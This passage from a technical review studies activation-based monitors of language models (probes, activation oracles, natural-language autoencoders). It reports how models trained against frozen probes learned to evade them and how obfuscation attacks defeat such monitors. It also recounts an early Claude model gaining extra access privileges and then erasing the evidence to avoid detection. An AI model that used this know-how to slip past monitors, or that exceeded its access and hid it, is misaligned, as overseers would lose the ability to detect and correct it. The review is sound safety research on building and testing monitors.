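A decoder can write the wrong word when its prior probabilities outweigh the evidence in the activation. Suppose it has to name a patient called Oksana, but before it receives the activation, it gives "John" 100 times the probability of "Oksana". If the activation favours "Oksana" by a factor of 10, "John" is still 10 times as likely, and the decoder will usually write it. A linear probe is also affected by how common a property was in its training data, but mostly through the constant *b*, which a developer can correct by moving the threshold. A decoder's prior probabilities vary with the question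 and the word, so moving a single threshold can't correct them.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to reduce confabulation by separating reading the activation from answering questions about it. One model, the inverter, reconstructs the original text from an activation without seeing a question. A second model, which receives neither the activation nor the original text, answers questions from the inverter's text. An auditor can check whether a wrong detail in an answer was already in that text.

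The inverter first practises reconstructing texts of up to 64 tokens from the activation at the last token. It then writes eight versions of each text, and the researchers score them:

score = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × names and numbers

The first two terms measure how well a model can answer questions from the reconstruction, and the third measures whether the reconstruction's names and numbers match the original. Preference training then makes higher-scoring versions more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. It raised the overall question-answering score on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.458 to 0.608, compared with 0.423 for an activation oracle and 0.475 for a LatentQA decoder.

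Zhao and colleagues also tested the decoders on 250 one-sentence patient summaries, a kind of text that none of them had trained on:

| Method | Invented a name | Correct name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 99% | 1% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA decoder | 90% | 9% | 39% | 100% |
| Two-stage method, before preference training | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% |
| Two-stage method, after preference training | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% |
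| No activation or text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The two-stage method invented far fewer names even before preference training, so the improvement seems to come from writing without a question that requires a name. But the method almost never recovered the correct name, and after preference training its accuracy on the patient's sex was no better than with no information.

Decoders have been shown to confabulate, and this remedy mostly replaces invented details with missing ones. That reduces false alarms but doesn't help a monitor catch deception, and an omission could even be easier to overlook. Confabulation might also let deception evade the decoder, though this is conjecture. If a model's activations gave only weak evidence of deception in an otherwise routine task, the decoder might default to describing the routine task.

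### The wording of the question

An oracle's answer depends on the question as well as the activation, whereas a fitted probe applies the same weights every time. Some of this sensitivity has been shown to cause errors. For example, oracles can favour the last option in a question or answer "No" by default. Zhao and colleagues point out that when one model both reads the activation and answers, a wrong answer could mean either that the model failed to recover the information or that it failed to use it.

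A developer can remove much of a constant bias by keeping the question's wording fixed and setting the threshold on innocent transcripts. A more serious problem would arise if a target model learned to change the oracle's answer to one wording while other wordings still exposed it, or if its changes carried over to every wording. Both possibilities are conjectural. The closest available evidence doesn't measure how sensitive an oracle is to wording. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions helped Qwen3-8B with almost all of 32 question wordings, but the questions went to Qwen, which read the descriptions, and not to the NLA.

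### Decoders on fine-tuned models

Retraining a decoder for every fine-tuned model takes a lot of compute, so a decoder trained on the original model needs to work on the fine-tuned ones too. Torrielli and colleagues tested this by applying unchanged NLA verbalizers for four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to twelve versions fine-tuned to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions included the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions, depending on the model.

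This result also rules out text inversion as the explanation. The researchers compared positions where the three versions of a model had processed the same text, which contained none of the secret words. A decoder that only reconstructed this text could not give different answers for the three versions, but the descriptions named a version's own secret at 12 to 25% of these positions and another version's secret at no more than 2.8%.

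Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured transfer by how well the NLAs reconstructed activations. They tested 20 secret-keeping versions of each model on neutral prompts and on prompts about the secret-word game. The activation shift in the table is the squared distance that fine-tuning moved an activation, divided by the usual spread of the original model's activations. A shift of 1 is as large as the usual variation between neutral prompts.

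| Target model | Shift on game prompts | Change in variance explained, game prompts | Change in variance explained, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

Three of the four NLAs transferred with little or no loss. On Llama, reconstruction became much worse, especially on the prompts that brought out the hidden behaviour, which matter most to an auditor. Torrielli and colleagues' verbalizer could still name the secrets of fine-tuned Llama models, so worse reconstruction doesn't necessarily make a particular fact unreadable. But after heavier training, an NLA can reconstruct activations too poorly to be useful, as the Qwen2.5-7B NLA did on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

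Decoders have been shown to fail through this kind of drift. Linear probes can drift too, but retraining a decoder takes more resources than refitting a probe and may introduce a blind spot.

Retraining a decoder can help when the training signal is right. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training the Qwen NLA on differences between secret-keeping models and their original. They used six models with different secrets and gave the NLA a bonus for naming the right word. On seven models with new secrets, the NLA named the correct word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%, and mentions of the other models' secrets mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the same approach raised the rate only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Unlike the oracles with blind spots, these NLAs were trained on several secrets and rewarded for reporting them. They also received the difference from a known original, which isolates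 what fine-tuning changed.

### What an auditor can do with text

A decoder's text can reveal what kind of misbehaviour to look for, whereas a probe's score only measures a property that someone has already chosen. Bazzani and Mossing describe an Anthropic investigation in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra access privileges and then removed the evidence. According to the NLA descriptions, the clean-up was an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit were meant to look innocent. An auditor can check these claims against the model's commands. Šekrst and Geld say that Anthropic reads NLA descriptions for recurring themes and looks for independent confirmation, which is sensible because the details are unreliable.

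Descriptions can also help locate a threat. On transcripts containing injected instructions, Torrielli and colleagues found that descriptions of tokens inside the injected passage were 13 to 66 times as likely to mention the threat as descriptions of other tokens. They also trained a simple classifier to choose which tokens to describe, using only the structure of the chat. On three of their four datasets, describing the 5% of tokens it ranked highest retained 95.8% of the success rate from describing every token. That makes a slow decoder more practical, although the classifier relied on threats appearing in predictable parts of the conversations in each dataset.

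With an oracle, the auditor can follow up on a suspicious answer without collecting new labels. If the oracle reports that an agent is hiding an error, the auditor can ask which error and check the corresponding tool output. A specific answer that the output confirms is much stronger evidence than another "Yes", while an answer that the output contradicts suggests that the oracle is confabulating.

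Checking whether repeated answers agree can filter out guesses, but not errors the decoder makes consistently. Blasi Núñez and colleagues' NLAs frequently mentioned "book", and less often "song", for models hiding other words. The oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* often remained confident while suppressing the correct word, so repeated answers could agree on the same wrong one. An auditor would learn more by giving the same activations to the base oracle, which had not learned to suppress that word.

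## What happened when detectors met models that had learned to evade?

No target model in those studies had been trained against the decoder that read it. Most experiments that train a model to lower a detector's score have used probes. The most thorough is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which tested whether training a model directly against probes makes it safer. The study measured behaviour separately from the probes' scores, so its results can distinguish better behaviour from evasion.

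### Training models against probes

The researchers used three models. Two readily answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developer never trained it to refuse, and an altered Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer tended to refuse. The third, Qwen3-14B, often contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, so the researchers trained it against probes for dishonesty.

At each step, the model wrote answers to a batch of prompts, the probes scored every token of the answers, and training adjusted the model's weights to reduce:

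loss = average over tokens of Σ*ₖ* max(0, 1 + *zₖ*) + *β* × drift

Here *zₖ* is probe *k*'s score for a token, positive when the probe flags it. Drift measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary instructions have moved from the original model's, and *β* sets how heavily drift counts. With a single probe, a token that scores 0.5 contributes 1.5, and one that scores −1 or lower contributes nothing.

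The loss depended only on the probes' scores, so the model had no incentive to keep giving harmful answers. This makes the experiment a milder test of a detector than reinforcement learning that rewards the bad behaviour itself. The runs were also short, at 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty.

The main comparison was between one linear probe and the detector that combines 16 nonlinear probes. The researchers tried freezing the detector, continuing to train it after every update to the model, and replacing it with a newly trained one after every update. The table shows how harmful the models' answers to 40 direct requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each score comes from the point in the run where the model was least harmful on a separate set of prompts while keeping at least 95% of its original performance on general tests.

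| Detector | How the researchers updated it | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | Frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| One linear probe | Continued training | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | Continued training | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| One linear probe | New probe each time | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | New probes each time | 0.05 | 0.22 |

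Both kinds of frozen detector stopped tracking the models' behaviour. The probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness on the other set of prompts never fell below 0.40. The nonlinear detector's extra capacity didn't help here, since models trained against it stayed slightly more harmful than those trained against the linear probe.

Refitting either detector made the models much less harmful. With continued training of the nonlinear detector, their harmfulness scores also stayed at 0.07 or below under two standard jailbreak methods, though neither method was designed to defeat this kind of training.

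### How the frozen probes failed

The frozen linear probe failed in a simple way. Training moved the activations for harmful and benign answers in the same direction, and the two groups stayed separable. If every activation moves by the same vector *t*, the score becomes:

*w*·(*h* + *t*) + *b* = (*w*·*h* + *b*) + *w*·*t*

Every score therefore changes by the same amount. Suppose harmful answers score about 2 and benign ones about −2, and training lowers both by 4. The harmful answers now score about −2 and the benign ones about −6, so a threshold of 0 flags nothing. A threshold of −4 would separate them as well as before, and the probe's AUROC would be unchanged.

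Real activations don't all move by the same vector, but the example suggests that part of the failure came from the threshold. Resetting the threshold on innocent answers from the changed model might have recovered some of the lost detection. The study did not test the old probe with a new threshold, only fresh probes, so its results don't show how much this would have helped. A new threshold would probably have helped less in the runs with refitted probes, where the probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees as it followed the model's representation.

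Frozen probes can also fail when nothing in training targets them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fitted to a small model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information they had detected was still present. He repaired them by fitting a formula that converts the new model's activations into the old model's:

*h*_old ≈ *Ah*_new + *c*

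Fitting the matrix *A* and the vector *c* requires running both models on the same text but doesn't require labels. The conversion restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Dingeto cites a separate study that found the same drift and repair in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

The same conversion might let an old activation oracle read a new model's activations, which would take much less compute than retraining the oracle. Nobody seems to have tested this. The conversion might fail if the new model was trained against a detector, because that training could change the activations for the monitored property in a way that doesn't show up on ordinary text.

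### Did the nonlinear detector do better?

Among the refitted detectors in the table, the nonlinear one left the model less harmful in three of four comparisons. But the researchers also scored the same models on the same 40 prompts before a later experiment, and the results differed noticeably. Llama trained against new nonlinear probes scored 0.22 in one test and 0.38 in the other. In the second set of scores, the nonlinear detector left both models less harmful than the linear probe did with continued training, but the linear probe did better on both when the researchers fitted new probes each time.

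The researchers also tried a single nonlinear probe and a set of linear ones. All four detectors showed similar trade-offs between harmfulness and general performance. Varying the number of nonlinear probes from 1 to 64 made little difference on Mistral, though 64 did slightly better than the rest.

Continued training updated only the nonlinear detector's final weights. The first layer, which creates the curved boundary, stayed fixed. This worked about as well as replacing the whole detector, so the first layer's original features seem to have remained useful as the model changed.

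For honesty, the study compared only refitted detectors. It used 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The original Qwen3-14B was honest on 47% of the prompts. This rose to 63% after training against one linear probe, 70% against the 16 nonlinear probes, and 75% against a set of linear probes.

The highest score therefore came from a detector with flat boundaries. With only 100 prompts, the gap between 63% and 75% is a little under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it favours using several probes over probes with curved boundaries.

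### What the models did instead

Answers that scored as less harmful weren't always good answers. The models trained against refitted harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. They usually steered the request towards something harmless, left out the dangerous content, or wrote broken text. For example, when asked for bomb-making instructions, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Broken text made up a large share of the answers, particularly on Mistral.

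This outcome counts as successful training by the study's measure, and it isn't evasion, because the harmful answer was gone. But some of the improvement came from the model losing the ability to write coherently on certain subjects. With the honesty training, Qwen's answers stayed coherent, and it became more honest by challenging false premises or admitting facts it had previously concealed.

The safety gains were also easy to undo by accident. Fine-tuning the nonlinear-trained Llama on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, reached only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. A developer who used this method would therefore still need a working detector.

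### What a fresh linear probe could still find

The researchers checked for such a detector by fitting new linear probes to the finished models. The table shows the highest AUROC at any layer on held-out examples:

| Trained against | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| One refitted linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
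| 16 refitted nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The models trained against frozen harmfulness probes gave almost identical figures, from 0.85 to 0.90. These models had learned to evade their original detector, but a new linear probe could still separate harmful from benign text. Training against nonlinear probes also didn't make the property detectable only by nonlinear probes.

The small drops in AUROC could matter more in practice than they appear to. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.88 corresponds to catching about 25% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while 0.85 corresponds to about 19%. The harmfulness probes were therefore weak monitors even before training. The dishonesty probes did extremely well on data like their training data, but on MASK, where the study measured honesty, a probe on the original model had an AUROC of only 0.73.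 Training lowered it to 0.72 with the linear probe and 0.69 with the nonlinear ones.

The held-out examples for harmfulness were also answers from a public dataset, not ones the trained models had written. The test shows that the models still represented harmfulness when they processed harmful text, but it's less informative about whether a probe would catch the harmful answers they still produced. On one harmless recipe, a fresh probe scored the word "bomb" highest, so it may partly have been detecting dangerous subjects rather than harmful intent.

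These results bear on a dispute about whether developers should train on interpretability signals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, has called this "the most forbidden technique" because models might learn to evade the tools that auditors rely on. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, Nanda (2026) is unsure whether using the technique on frontier models would be a net benefit, but argues that it would be a mistake not to find out. Models learned to evade the frozen probes, as Mowshowitz feared, but not the refitted ones, at least over 50 updates on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

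### Probes under deliberate attack

Researchers have also tested probes against models and inputs designed to evade detection while keeping the bad behaviour. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that activation monitors are not robust to such attacks, though some probe designs were harder to evade than others, and evasion made a model worse at writing database code. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that token-by-token monitors were highly vulnerable, while probes that use the highest token score or learn which tokens to weigh stayed robust.

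The second finding suggests that how a detector combines tokens can matter a great deal, even when it scores each token with a simple probe. A language decoder that receives activations from many tokens might gain a similar benefit. Researchers who compared it with a probe that reads only one token, or averages them all, would then wrongly attribute that benefit to the decoder's use of language.

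The loss of performance on database code suggests that evasion can make a model worse at tasks that need the information it is hiding. This task was complex, so the loss may be smaller for simple behaviours. Developers could also watch for such losses, since a model that suddenly gets worse at a demanding task might be hiding something from a monitor.

### An activation oracle on models that evade probes

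Only one experiment seems to have directly compared an activation oracle with linear probes on models that had learned to evade detection. In this informal project from January 2026, the oracle lost less of its ability to detect concepts than the probes did on Gemma 2 9B, but more on Gemma 3 27B.

The measurements are too weak to show whether the oracle is harder to evade than the probe. The biggest problem is the oracle's false-positive rate, which was above 25% for some concepts. Suppose an oracle flags 90% of positive cases and 25% of negative ones, while a probe flags 90% and 1%. If a model removed every trace of the concept, each detector would flag positive cases only as often as negative ones, so the oracle's detection rate would fall by 65 percentage points and the probe's by 89. The oracle would look more robust, even though neither detector could still tell positive cases from negative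 ones.

This bias towards the oracle could explain some of its advantage on the smaller model, and would make its worse result on the larger model more notable. The project's author also chose concepts that the oracle could already detect fairly well, which may have helped it.

Other choices worked against the oracle. It had to answer "Yes" or "No", and the project recorded the word instead of the gap between the two words' scores. The answer would flip if that gap fell from 0.5 to −0.5 but stay the same if it fell from 5 to 1, a much larger loss of signal. The author later regretted using yes-or-no answers.

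The oracle also received only the activation from the last token of each text, as did the probes. This kept the inputs equal but didn't suit the oracle. In earlier tests, oracles could do much better with more tokens, and the choice of token could change their accuracy several times over.

The dataset was also small. Each concept had eight template sentences, three of them for testing, so a single sentence could account for a third of a concept's result. Results varied widely between concepts, and for no clear reason the oracle on the smaller model remained excellent at detecting birds. How well an oracle detects birds may be a poor guide to how well it would detect deception.

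The two target models differ in generation as well as size, so the reversal can't be attributed to size. Evasion also transferred less well to new concepts on the larger model, so the oracle was compared with probes that had lost less performance. The author relied heavily on AI-written code, had done only an initial check of it, and advised readers to treat the results with caution. When a reader pointed out that the larger model's results contradicted the project summary's claim that evasion hurts oracles less than probes, the author agreed that the summary was misleading. No one appears to have replicated the experiment.

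### Transferred and direct pressure

Even a careful version of that experiment would have a deeper limitation, because the models had learned to evade linear probes and nothing in their training had taught them to evade the oracle. Any effect on the oracle came indirectly from training against the probes.

Surviving transferred pressure is weak evidence that a detector is hard to evade. Suppose a probe's score is the first entry of an activation and an oracle's gap between "Yes" and "No" is the second. At (1, 0.2), both detect the property. The shortest change that brings the probe's score to zero is (−1, 0), which doesn't affect the oracle. A change of (0, −0.2), only a fifth as long, would bring the oracle's gap to zero. The oracle is therefore easier to evade than the probe, but it survives the pressure on the probe because it relies on a different direction.

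Conversely, if a model learned to evade this oracle, the probe would still work, and a researcher who tested only that case would conclude that probes are more robust. A fair comparison needs one model trained against the probe and another trained equally hard against the oracle, with both detectors tested on both models at the same false-positive rate.

No published study appears to have trained a target model's weights against an activation oracle or an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained only the two halves of the NLA and left the target model unchanged, so the accuracy of the NLA's descriptions is not evidence of how well it would work against a target that was learning to evade it.

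The computation an NLA requires may be one reason for the gap. In the harmfulness experiment, the model wrote 16 answers of up to 256 tokens at each of 50 updates, so the probes had up to about 205,000 activations to score. A probe scores each activation with one weighted sum. An NLA that wrote 500 tokens about each would write up to about 100 million tokens, although researchers could reduce this by sampling only some of the activations.

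The closest published work is an informal and preliminary post, *Can you hide from a natural language autoencoder* (2026), which found that the describing half of an NLA can be made to give wrong or uninformative descriptions. The post covers one model at one layer, and its test of secret-keeping used only four words. The target models in that test also became worse at the behaviour they were supposed to hide, so the descriptions may sometimes have left out the secret because less of it was present in the activations. The result is a reason not to assume NLAs are robust, but it can't be compared with the results for probes.

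Training a target model to suit an NLA could also cause problems without any attempt at evasion. Dingeto trained small models to bring their activations closer to the reconstructions. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and its reconstruction is (3, 0), because the reconstruction misses whatever the second entry encodes. Training then pulls the second entry towards zero. At every strength he tested, this removed content that a linear probe could previously read, and new probes couldn't recover it. The models still predicted text as well as before. A developer might mistake the better reconstruction score for a sign that the model had become easier to monitor.

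Dingeto had more success with the opposite approach, training a model to keep chosen information readable. He added small linear classifiers during the training of Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model, and rewarded the model when they could identify which of 64 chosen words had appeared in the recent text. Independently fitted probes then detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for an ordinary version of the model. Any decline in the model's text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

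A new NLA trained on that model also improved, but much less. Of its statements that a word had appeared, 44% were correct, up from 6% on the ordinary model. Better reconstructors raised this to as much as 63%, while a linear probe that found the same share of the words was correct about 80% of the time. The probe made better use of information that was available to both detectors. The benefit wears off within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning unless the developer keeps the classifiers in the training, and it covers only words chosen in advance.
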